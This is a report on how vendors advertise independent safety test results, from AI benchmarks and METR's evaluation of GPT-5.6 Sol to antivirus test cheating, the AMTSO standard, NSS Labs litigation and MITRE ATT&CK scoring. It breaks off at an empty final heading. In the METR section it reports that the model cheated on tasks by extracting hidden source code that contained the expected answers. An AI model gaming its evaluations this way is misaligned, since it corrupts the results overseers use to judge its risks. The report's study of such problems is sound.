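# How companies promote independent AI safety test results, and what disclosure keeps the tests credible

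## How an independent safety result reaches a buyer

Companies that sell artificial intelligence systems often let outsiders test those systems for safety. A test is independent if someone other than the seller runs it, regardless of who pays for it or sets its terms. Many of these tests are safety benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to measure how often a system behaves harmfully or how often someone can make it do so. The results appear in product launches, in the technical documents ("system cards") that companies publish with a new model, and in government rules. Antivirus software, corporate security products and computer chips had outside testers long before chatbots did, and their vendors also advertise the results. In all these markets, a company can give customers the wrong idea of its product even if every result it publishes is true. This report covers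 how much testers and companies have to disclose to prevent that.

Four parties are involved in an independent safety result. The vendor sells the model or product being tested. The tester designs or runs the test and publishes the results. The buyer uses the results to choose; *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who compares candidate models on a single safety score. The regulator increasingly relies on the same results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review from the European Commission's research centre, describes the role of benchmarks in several articles of the EU AI Act, including the one that determines which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk. Apollo Research (2026), itself a tester, warned that poor access for evaluators could undermine that act and newer laws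 in California and New York.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists model developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers as testers. It attributes the lack of a common disclosure norm to these groups' different positions and interests.

### From the decision to be tested to the press release

Before a result reaches the public, the vendor decides whether to enter the test, which version to submit, whether the result is released, and how to word it. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June by the research nonprofit METR (2026), shows when these choices arise. METR tried to measure the longest software task the model could complete on its own, because a model able to automate AI research would pose dangers that a chatbot does not.

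Before a model is released, the vendor alone decides whether an independent tester can evaluate it, because nobody else can supply it. After release, the vendor has less control. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023. METR labels twelve as partnerships and three, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, as having no company involvement. An opt-out (a refusal to be tested, or a request that the tester leave a result out) therefore does not always work, but it does prevent the tester from evaluating anything the vendor has not released.

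The company then gives the tester access. OpenAI, for example, gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. The tested version, meaning the exact product, settings and added safeguards that the tester examined, may differ from what customers get. Either version can be the right one to test, depending on the question. Testing a version with fewer safeguards can show what a model could do in the worst case, but not how the shipped product responds to a teenager.

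The tester makes most of the configuration choices, including the harness (the software that gives an agent tools, memory and retries) and the budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyberattack exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A low score on a test of dangerous capability suggests that a model is safe, so a weak harness or a small token budget makes the vendor's model look safer. OpenAI asks testers to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This should raise scores, which goes against OpenAI's interest in looking safe but not its interest in looking capable.

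METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, METR estimated that the model had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

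OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before it could be published. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight. METR had put the same notice on its November 2025 report about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from its contracts, which require the company's written approval before a tester publishes. OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as the reasons, and adds that it never ties payment to results (METR takes no payment, only access and free usage). I think any contract like this leaves readers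 unable to tell whether the vendor has blocked other evaluations, even if it never has.

The vendor writes the press release alone, so it can choose which figure to quote. METR published both 11 hours and 270 hours. In a case like this one, 11 hours would sound reassuring to a regulator, and 270 would sound impressive to a customer.

### Selection, framing and falsification

Selection means choosing which tests to enter, which versions to submit and which results to publish. For example, a vendor might test several private variants of a model and publish only the best score. Framing means choosing the comparison, measure and wording used to present a true result.

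In July 2024, Chan analyzed several launch announcements in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*. The models are now out of date and most of the tests measured capability, but the same techniques can be used to promote safety results. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7 percent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, against 86.8 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, while its rivals had not. Under the same conditions as its rivals, it scored 87.2, which reduced its lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. In an example of framing, OpenAI disclosed its own method in the caption but did not make clear that the other models had been tested differently. The announcement was also selective, covering only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Opus, so Chan could not tell how GPT-4o had done on the other four.

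Chan's most telling case concerns safety, although the vendor, OpenAI, ran the test itself. OpenAI measured whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and split the task into five stages. It applied a statistical correction meant for five unrelated hypotheses, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to one task, and that adding them up does give a significant effect for people with some expertise. Nobody disputes the underlying data, so the finding depends on the choice of measure.

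A vendor falsifies a result when it invents or alters a number, or rigs the test so that the number is untrue of the product it names. Antivirus vendors did the latter when they sent testers a different product from the one they sold. Chan considers outright fraud rare and specific benchmark claims almost always correct. If so, a rule that only forbids false numbers will rarely apply.

### Five equally safe models and ten tests

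Selection takes neither bad faith nor much effort. Suppose five vendors sell equally safe models, and ten testers each run a test unrelated to the others, so that a model's place on one test gives no hint of its place on the next. Each test has one winner. A given model has a four-in-five chance of missing first place on any one test, and it misses on all ten with probability 0.8^10, about 11 percent. So the chance that it comes first at least once is

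1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89 percent.

On average, 4.5 of the five vendors have a win to announce, and all five do 52 percent of the time. With twenty tests, a given model's chance of at least one win rises to 99 percent. Each press release would be true and would name an independent tester, but a buyer who read them all would learn nothing about which model is safer, because all five are equally safe.

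Real tests overlap, which lowers the figure. If all ten always produced the same ranking, it would fall to 20 percent. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. They found that three underlying factors explain 77 percent of the variance between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. If the ten tests behaved like three independent ones, the figure would be 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 percent.

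That is probably too low for close competitors. Part of the correlation across a large and varied group comes from the difference between very strict models and very lax ones. When models are nearly level, the shared factors barely separate them, and the quirks of each test decide which one ranks first. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compared 13 open models on five harm benchmarks, is consistent with this. Rankings were stable at the extremes, but models that had undergone further training changed rank substantially from one set-up to another.

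In data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that did well on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on one that penalises refusing harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Negative correlations like these raise a model's chance of coming first on at least one test. Among five models, a given model has a 36 percent chance of doing so on two unrelated tests, and a 40 percent chance on two tests that rank the models in exactly opposite order.

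How closely real tests are related depends on which ones a vendor can choose from. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across a much wider set of 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. For refusal and bias, the correlations were frequently near zero or negative. Near-independence is therefore a realistic assumption for a good part of the field, which makes the 89 percent figure less artificial than it looks.

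Wang and colleagues compare 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks for AI agents. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. It came second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. GPT-4.1-nano came first on that benchmark. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. On R-Judge, o3-mini was best at clearing harmless records and Llama-3.1-8B was worst, clearing 4 percent of them. DeepSeek-V3 came first when R-Judge was scored a different way. Wang and colleagues stress that the benchmarks target different behaviours, so disagreement does not discredit any of them. Still, the headline "first of 18 on an agent-safety benchmark" would have been true for four of the models.

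Nobody seems to have directly measured how selecting results affects safety claims, but forecasting researchers have measured the effect in their own field. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) looked for the datasets that best suited each of thirteen forecasting methods. With four datasets, the number most studies in that field report, 46 percent of the methods could be presented as the best and 77 percent as among the top three. The top-three figure was still 77 percent with six datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) had earlier made a deliberately empty idea look good by reporting results on twenty well-chosen datasets. Its conclusion matters to a buyer: an outsider has essentially no way of knowing whether someone chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

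### Why buyers cannot easily check

A buyer can tell within a week whether a model writes decent code, but serious safety failures are too rare to assess that quickly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates real-world failure rates by multiplying the share of harmful test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations in which such prompts occur. For Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, the estimated rate for self-harm is about 1 in 100,000 queries. At that rate, a buyer who tries 1,000 ordinary queries has a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure, and would need about 300,000 queries for a 95 percent chance. A service that handles a million queries a day would have about ten failures daily.

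Buyers often can't rerun the tester's own test either, because the tester keeps the questions secret. Once questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming puzzles posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later. OpenAI therefore advises testers to prefer private or newly written tasks. But secrecy also prevents buyers from checking the test themselves, so they have to trust the tester. Public tests can also be hard to repeat. Another study that Eriksson and colleagues cite found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results.

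Models also change after the test, sometimes without notice and under the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that an auditor can detect a swap by comparing a service's answers with saved answers from the model the vendor claims to be running. Few buyers have saved answers to compare.

### What a fully reported score can still fail to show

Even if a vendor published every result for the exact version on sale, the score would be only as good as the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025), an Oxford-led study, examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, which is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with an AI screening step, and had 29 experts read the remaining 445, each of which introduced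 a benchmark.

Only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, so for the rest a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Most benchmarks (78.2 percent) included a definition of what they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". About four in ten benchmarks therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Just 53.4 percent of the papers presented any evidence of validity.

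The press release for the paper, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), also changed the wording of these findings. It states that around half of the benchmarks measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". In the paper, about a fifth lacked a definition, and the larger problem was disagreement over the definitions given.

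The review is limited as evidence about safety claims. It covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 8.1 percent of its sample concerned alignment, the category closest to safety. Yu and colleagues fill some of that gap by examining 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81 percent test only for risks known in advance, 79 percent reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish mild harm from grave harm.

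Even an honest vendor can mislead buyers if a test's label misdescribes what it measures. BBQ is a set of questions about ambiguous social situations, and its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on this score match their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Even when a vendor reports its results in full and discloses every setting, a higher BBQ accuracy may mostly reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

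## Antivirus tests and the products submitted to them, to 2020

In 2015 three antivirus testing labs caught two vendors tuning their products to the tests. The labs' measurements were correct in both cases, but the scores did not reflect the protection or speed that customers were getting. The industry later responded with a standard for testers and vendors, and one large tester challenged it in court.

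### How the labs score a product

An antivirus lab usually measures protection, false alarms and speed. It tests protection by exposing a computer running the product to malicious files and web addresses and recording the share the product blocks. It tests for false alarms by running harmless software and counting how often the product flags or blocks it. It tests speed by timing everyday tasks, such as opening applications, while the product is running.

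A lab needs to measure protection, false alarms and speed, because a product can easily do well on one by doing badly on another. A product that blocked everything would have perfect protection but be useless, and a product can easily be fast if it checks very little. Even a low rate of false alarms is a nuisance, since nearly all the files on a computer are clean. A product that wrongly flags one clean file in 1,000 would raise about 200 alarms on a machine with 200,000 files.

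The lab also has to know which of its files are malicious. A former antivirus developer, in the comments under *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (Cluley, 2015), recalled a test from about 25 years earlier in which the tester counted a file as a virus if any product flagged it, so the product with the most false alarms won.

Labs turn these scores into certificates, rankings and awards, which vendors use in their advertising. NSS Labs, a testing company in Austin, Texas, rated products "Recommended", "Neutral" or "Caution" relative to others in the same test. In February 2017 it published its first test of "advanced endpoint protection", which is security software for computers and phones. Cylance ranked third of 13 products and issued a press release about its "Recommended" rating, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block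 Industry Report Fails*. The full product comparison cost $2,500.

NSS later made selection easier for vendors by removing the names of those with low scores and "Caution" ratings from its 2019 test results. Its chief executive, Jason Brvenik, called this a "promote, not demote" approach, according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*. A buyer who could not find a vendor's name in the results could no longer tell whether its product had done badly or had not been tested.

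### Qihoo 360 and the engine its customers did not get

Qihoo 360, a Chinese vendor of free security software, sold a product with four engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. Bitdefender, another antivirus company, supplied one, and Qihoo built another, called QVM.

Three labs published a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, on 30 April 2015 (the date is from Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*). They found that every product Qihoo submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine switched on and QVM switched off. As far as they could determine, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. Their test data suggested that customers were getting considerably less protection and were more likely to get false alarms.

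Customers could change the settings themselves, but most people never do, so most labs test a product with its default settings. When the labs asked for an explanation, Qihoo confirmed that it had adjusted some settings for testing. It had turned on detection of cracked software and key generators (programs that produce fake licence keys) and directed online lookups to servers closer to the labs. It did not confirm that the engine settings also differed until the labs had asked several more times. The labs revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

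Qihoo denied any manipulation. According to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the company said it had clearly declared the configuration when it submitted the software. It said the public version used its own engine because most of its users had phones with little computing power, and that it had turned on the other engine "to satisfy lab conditions". It also called the labs' standards outdated and too closely based on the habits of Western internet users, and withdrew from all three labs' tests.

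Both sides therefore accepted that the two configurations differed, but disagreed over whether Qihoo had told the labs. That disagreement affects how we judge Qihoo's honesty, but it matters much less to buyers. Anyone who chose the product because of its certificate would have got the weaker settings either way, unless the labs had passed on Qihoo's declaration. In 2025, Meta likewise entered a special variant of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard.

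Some critics blamed the labs for accepting software from the vendor. The former developer who commented on Cluley's article argued that a tester should always get the product the way a customer does. Another commenter replied with a quote from the owner of AV-Comparatives, who had said that vendors only name the product to test and the lab downloads it from the official website. But downloading it would not have been enough, because the labs found the test configuration even in copies on "ostensibly public" sections of Qihoo's websites. To detect the difference, a lab would have had to compare its copy with the ones that customers in Qihoo's main markets were installing.

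### Tencent and the files its scanner skipped

Qihoo responded to the labs' investigation by accusing two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of similar tricks. The labs examined both companies' products and found hidden markers naming several test labs, which suggested the software behaved differently depending on where it ran. Qihoo's own products contained similar markers. The labs found no evidence that the markers gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and accepted their explanations.

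Until then, the labs had checked only their protection tests for manipulation. When AV-TEST checked its speed tests, it found strong evidence that another vendor was exempting certain files and programs from scanning based on their names. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* reprints the lab's announcement, which did not name the company. Within a week, the three labs identified the vendor as Tencent.

In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*, John Hawes, then chief of operations at Virus Bulletin, explained how Tencent did it. The company had listed the applications and files that AV-TEST used in its speed test, and its scanner skipped them. When the labs changed the applications, the list appeared to change too. Hawes thought Tencent could keep up because its software sent data from every user back to the company, which made it very hard for a lab to keep its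 test secret.

The optimisations were in all recent public versions of Tencent's products. The labs concluded that the optimisations did little for ordinary users and could weaken protection, because an attacker could give a malicious file one of the exempt names. The labs revoked all affected awards from 2015 and promised stricter controls.

The former developer blamed the test more than Tencent. He wrote that randomly renaming the files before each run would take seconds and would have made the trick useless. He was right about the remedy, but the weak test does not excuse Tencent, because the trick may have left its customers more exposed.

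The two cases call for different safeguards. A lab that compared its copy of Qihoo's product with a customer's copy would have found the switched engines. That comparison would not have exposed the problem with Tencent's product, because the tested and shipped versions were the same. Tencent's speed score was misleading because the product detected the test, so the lab could catch it only by changing the test or inspecting the software.

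### What the AMTSO standard requires

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit founded in 2008, has both vendors and testers as members. It adopted a formal standard in May 2018 and revised it in June 2019. The revised version, *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), covers how testers and vendors deal with each other and leaves the choice of test method to the tester. AMTSO warns that following the standard does not ensure accurate results.

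A tester who wants AMTSO to confirm that a test complies must notify all potential vendors at least five business days before it starts. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days, so the notice lasts more than a week. The tester also sends a test plan that sets out the purpose, method, computer set-up, product settings and scoring, and gives reasonable information about where the malware comes from. The plan appears on AMTSO's public website by the time the results come out.

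A vendor can ask the tester to leave its product out, but the tester has to agree only if the test plan offers an opt-out. AMTSO encourages testers to name the vendors that asked for exclusion and were tested anyway, but does not require it.

Each vendor in the test can become a "Participant" at no extra cost. A Participant discloses certain information to the tester. In return, it can check how the tester configured its product and comment on its results on AMTSO's website, where the tester can reply once. A vendor that declines may comment only on its reasons for declining.

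Vendors have a weaker right to dispute results than to comment on them. A tester may offer no dispute process, or may restrict it to Participants or even to "clients receiving additional paid consultancy services". A paying vendor could then get errors corrected when a non-paying competitor could not. If a tester limits access and only some vendors take part in disputes, it must note this next to the scores.

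In the published results, the tester must disclose how it funded the test, what other services vendors could have bought from it, and any material conflicts of interest. It must also state which product versions it tested and how it obtained them, and link to a compliance page on AMTSO's website. AMTSO commits to finishing its compliance check within two business days of the end of the test.

#### The 2015 cases under these rules

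Two of the required disclosures closely match the 2015 cases. A Participant must tell the tester about any material difference between the tested product and the one a typical customer gets. AMTSO mentions "golden samples" here, meaning copies that a vendor prepares to perform especially well in a test and does not distribute to ordinary users. Qihoo's configuration fits that description. A Participant must also disclose any feature it knows prevents accurate testing, including one that treats files differently because of names or folders that testers use. Tencent's list would fall under that rule.

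But these duties apply only to Participants, so a vendor with something to hide can avoid them by declining that status. A separate rule forbids every vendor in the test from revising a product during the test to affect the results, and gives features tuned to known test environments as an example. Qihoo could have argued that this rule did not apply because it had chosen its settings before the test began.

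The standard also requires a Participant to declare a difference, but not to remove it. The tester has to publish relevant disclosures, except those the vendor marks as confidential, and may also publish whatever it discovers for itself. If Qihoo did declare its configuration, as it claimed, it might have satisfied the disclosure rule without its customers learning anything. The main penalty for a vendor that breaks the rules is the loss of Participant status, which is milder than the revoked awards of 2015.

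#### What vendors may say in advertisements

The standard hardly governs advertising. Participants must promise their best efforts to link to AMTSO's compliance information whenever they refer to the test publicly. If a vendor omits the link, AMTSO will encourage it to add one. Anyone who uses the results is "encouraged" to follow the tester's publishing policy and basic advertising law, under which claims must be truthful, fair and backed by evidence.

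Beyond that, the tester must set conditions for the use of its results and make sure that anyone with rights to them complies. AMTSO also asks testers and vendors to report serious misuse, and offers to help resolve it. A vendor with one good result out of ten can still advertise only that one. If a tester never publishes a test, AMTSO removes the notice and the test plan from its website, so a buyer cannot use the site to count abandoned tests. AMTSO does not certify private tests.

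### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a report

By the time AMTSO adopted its standard, NSS Labs was in court with CrowdStrike, a vendor of endpoint protection. CrowdStrike had hired NSS in April 2016 to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike considered the tests inaccurate, and NSS ran more. While they were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS got access to the software through a third party.

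CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, four days before the RSA Conference, a large security industry event where NSS planned to present its report. It asked the US District Court for the District of Delaware to block publication, arguing that NSS had broken their contract, misused trade secrets and induced someone else to break CrowdStrike's licence terms, which prohibited competitive analysis. Judge Gregory Sleet refused (*CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*). He doubted that NSS had used confidential information from the private tests, and found no trade secrets in the report.

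Sleet also reasoned that a tester's business would be in jeopardy if a company could halt publication whenever it questioned the method. Sleet added that if the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut them publicly, and buyers could judge from the exchange how far to trust NSS. The judge denied the request on 13 February, and NSS published its report, which ranked Falcon twelfth of 13 and rated it "Caution".

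The ruling did not establish that the report was accurate. In May 2019 the companies reached a confidential settlement, and NSS retracted the Falcon results and apologised. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS's statement that the test was incomplete and that NSS had not properly configured Falcon "with prevention capabilities enabled". The admission was part of a settlement with secret terms, so it is weaker evidence than an independent finding. It still carries some weight because it is a specific technical claim that damaged NSS's own reputation.

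If the admission is true, the tested version again differed from the product on sale, but this time the difference hurt the vendor. CrowdStrike contributed to the incomplete results by suspending NSS's access when it learned about the account used for the tests, according to a company statement in SecurityWeek. For more than two years, buyers had no accurate public statement from NSS about the results.

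CrowdStrike kept advertising other labs' results. In September 2019 it announced an award from SE Labs, a British tester, and called it "yet another third-party validation" (CrowdStrike, 2019).

### NSS Labs against AMTSO

On 18 September 2018 NSS filed its own suit, an antitrust case against AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. NSS alleged that vendors had met in San Francisco in February 2017 and agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with any tester that did not follow it. It also accused vendors of using licence terms to prevent comparative tests.

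The complaint cited an email that Mark Kennedy of Symantec sent to AMTSO members in May 2018. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, the email committed Symantec to using the standard for all tests it commissioned privately and to not dealing with testers that refused to follow it. Kennedy was a member of the working group that wrote the standard.

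NSS objected most strongly to advance notice, which it compared to giving vendors the answers before the test. This overstates what the standard requires, because testers must describe their method and the general source of their malware but need not supply the samples in advance. If a lab uses fresh malware, a week's notice should not help a vendor much. But the plan also describes the test computers, including their operating systems and whether they are virtual machines. A vendor could use these details to make its product recognise the lab. Tencent improved its speed scores just by knowing which applications the lab used.

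In a post quoted by DataCenterNews, NSS also argued that a single vendor that avoids a test stands out, but if a group agrees to boycott a lab, "each is insulated from criticism by being one among many". This argument applies even if the standard is a good one, because vendors can use a reasonable rule as a pretext for avoiding a tester whose results are unwelcome.

AMTSO argued that vendors and testers make fewer mistakes when they communicate, and that unfair tests lead vendors to spend money on passing them instead of on stopping threats. NSS's own test of Falcon supports the first point, since a vendor with the right to check its configuration would probably have noticed that prevention was off. Some testers also liked the standard. Simon Edwards of SE Labs, who like Kennedy was in the working group, reports in AMTSO's promotional leaflet that all the lab's endpoint protection tests have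 complied with the standard since 2018.

In the 2019 version, AMTSO lists 15 members of that group to demonstrate the group's "openness and balance". Ten worked for antivirus vendors and only two for testing labs, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs. Two more represented AMTSO itself, and one came from AppEsteem, which is neither a vendor nor a testing lab. NSS appears among the former members.

AMTSO had invoked a 2004 law that prevents courts from treating a standards body's conduct as automatically illegal if its procedures include a "balance of interests". In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court not to grant this protection without evidence, pointing out that AMTSO itself admitted that vendors outnumbered testers. The department did not accuse AMTSO of breaking the law.

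In *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development*, the legal scholars Baron and Larouche (2019) agree that balance is necessary but think the department defined it too narrowly. They argue that a standards body must actively seek balanced representation of the relevant interests, and that preventing one group from dominating is a separate requirement. They trace the idea to nineteenth-century engineering. An international association for testing materials, founded in 1898, aimed to divide its technical committees almost equally between producers and consumers. By that measure, AMTSO's working group lacked representatives of the companies and people who buy antivirus software, as well as testers.

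### How the case ended

Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed NSS's complaint on 13 August 2019 but allowed the company to amend it. She noted that the standard was voluntary and that NSS was still testing without following it. The complaint did not show how much of the market the defendants controlled, or that AMTSO had joined a boycott. The case against ESET was even weaker because ESET had voted against the standard. NSS's lawyer replied that ESET had wanted a stricter one, but NSS had not included that in its complaint. Symantec did not contest the conspiracy allegations at that stage, and the judge did not decide whether AMTSO qualified for protection under the 2004 law.

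NSS filed an amended complaint on 31 August. The remaining defendants asked the court to dismiss that complaint too, but NSS withdrew the case on 3 December, before the judge ruled. CrowdStrike had already left the case through its May settlement. No court decided whether vendors had boycotted NSS or whether the standard restrained competition.

In its announcement, NSS Labs (2019) credited AMTSO with progress towards a fairer and more balanced structure. An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit", and AMTSO did not tell SearchSecurity whether the suit had led it to change anything. AMTSO then asked for its legal fees, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in April 2020 because AMTSO had made the underlying motion conditional on an event that never happened (*NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc*, 2020).

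NSS Labs closed on 15 October 2020, and more than 40 people lost their jobs. The company blamed "Covid-related impacts" in a notice on its website, quoted in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Shuttered*. In SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, former employees described financial trouble that began well before the pandemic. A private equity firm had quietly bought the company in October 2019, while the antitrust case was still open. The lawsuits may have contributed to its problems, but neither explanation includes them.

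## Security vendors and the MITRE evaluations, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, the ATT&CK Evaluations run by MITRE, a US nonprofit that does security work for the government, have replayed the steps of known attackers against security products and reported what each product detected. MITRE publishes this data without scores, ranks or endorsements. NSS Labs, by contrast, turned its test data into ratings, and CrowdStrike went to court to block one of the lab's reports. Vendors calculated their own scores from MITRE's data, and several could claim 100 percent in the same round.

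### How MITRE runs a round

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists hackers' methods ("techniques", such as running a script) by purpose ("tactics", such as stealing passwords). Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE's staff pick a hacking group, study its malware and recreate its behaviour in an attack on a mock company network. They run the attack against each vendor's product, usually an endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool, which watches computers for intruders and alerts the security team. Separate protection tests measure whether the product blocks an attack.

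Vendors enter voluntarily, and in the 2020 round they paid for the evaluations, according to MITRE (2020). Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test" because MITRE announces the threat in advance. But MITRE engineer Lex Crumpton said in a Dark Reading interview excerpted by MITRE that vendors do not know exactly which techniques it will use.

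After the detection runs, each vendor gets a day to change its product's configuration and try again. The vendor can add detection rules, collect more data or alter the user interface, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. The extra day makes sense if the aim is to improve products, as Crumpton says it is. It is less helpful to a buyer, who wants to know what the product would have caught without the changes.

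### Counting detections

MITRE divides each attack into small steps and records what the product showed at each one. The most basic result is telemetry, a raw record that something happened, such as a program starting, with no sign that it was suspicious. An analyst would have to search for that record, whereas alerts draw the analyst's attention. MITRE grades alerts by how much they explain. A "General" alert flags suspicious activity, a "Tactic" alert adds the attacker's purpose, and a "Technique" alert identifies the method. All three count towards "analytic coverage", as Sophos explains to its resellers. "Visibility", a looser measure, also includes telemetry.

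Suppose a product is tested on 20 steps in two scenarios. It raises Technique alerts for all eight steps in the first scenario. Of the 12 steps in the second, it raises Technique alerts for four and General alerts for two, records telemetry for four, and misses two. The vendor then changes the configuration, and on the retest the product raises Technique alerts for the two steps it missed.

| What the vendor counts | Steps | Result |
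|---|---|---|
| Telemetry or alerts, including the retest | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Telemetry or alerts, first run only | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Alerts of any kind, including the retest | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Alerts of any kind, first run only | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Technique alerts, first run only | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Technique alerts, first run, first scenario only | 8 of 8 | 100% |

All six figures are correct. The vendor can claim 100 percent in two ways, and a competitor could truthfully report 60 percent for the same product.

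The gap between the result a vendor promotes and its overall result can be small. Murray gives three figures for one product in one round in *Sophos excels in the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*: Technique alerts for 100 percent of the steps in the Windows and Linux scenarios, Technique alerts for 78 of the 80 steps overall, and analytic coverage of 79 of the 80. Sophos listed the 100 percent first. The two steps without a Technique alert must have been in the remaining scenario, an attack on Apple computers.

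### Rival claims in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 SentinelOne reported detecting 108 of 109 steps, or 99 percent analytic coverage, and Techzine writes that no other vendor reported as many. A TechSpective article (2022) said Cybereason's results in the same round were the best in the history of the evaluations. The article promised "No spin or creative manipulation" and also invited readers to Cybereason's webinar. Both claims about the results could be true if the vendors were counting different things.

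Journalists also looked for a winner. eSecurity Planet explained that the evaluations don't have one, but it ranked the 30 participants using a method from Cynet, a participating vendor that placed in the top five. Nothing suggests that Cynet rigged the method, but a vendor helped set the ranking criteria because MITRE had set none.

The vendors' claims conflicted more directly in 2023. Palo Alto Networks said it was the only vendor with a perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft each reported 100 percent coverage. Techzine attributes the difference to steps that the CrowdStrike and Microsoft products logged as telemetry without raising an alert. On visibility, the looser measure, a table in eSecurity Planet lists five vendors at 100 percent: Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Cybereason and Cynet. SentinelOne scored 88 percent, compared with 99 percent the year before. The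 lower score does not necessarily mean its product got worse, because MITRE emulates different attackers each year.

Palo Alto Networks made the stronger claim. It later described its result as 100 percent "technique-level detections" without delays or configuration changes, which corresponds to the strictest full count in the table above. But a buyer who saw only "100 percent" in three advertisements could not have known that Palo Alto's claim was stronger.

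Anyone willing to go through MITRE's data could have checked the vendors' claims about their results. Nobody outside the labs could have done the same with Qihoo's antivirus scores, because the published results did not show which engine was switched on. In practice, few buyers manage to check claims against MITRE's data. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, because there is so much data and MITRE has not said which outcomes are better.

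### Why a perfect score can be a bad sign

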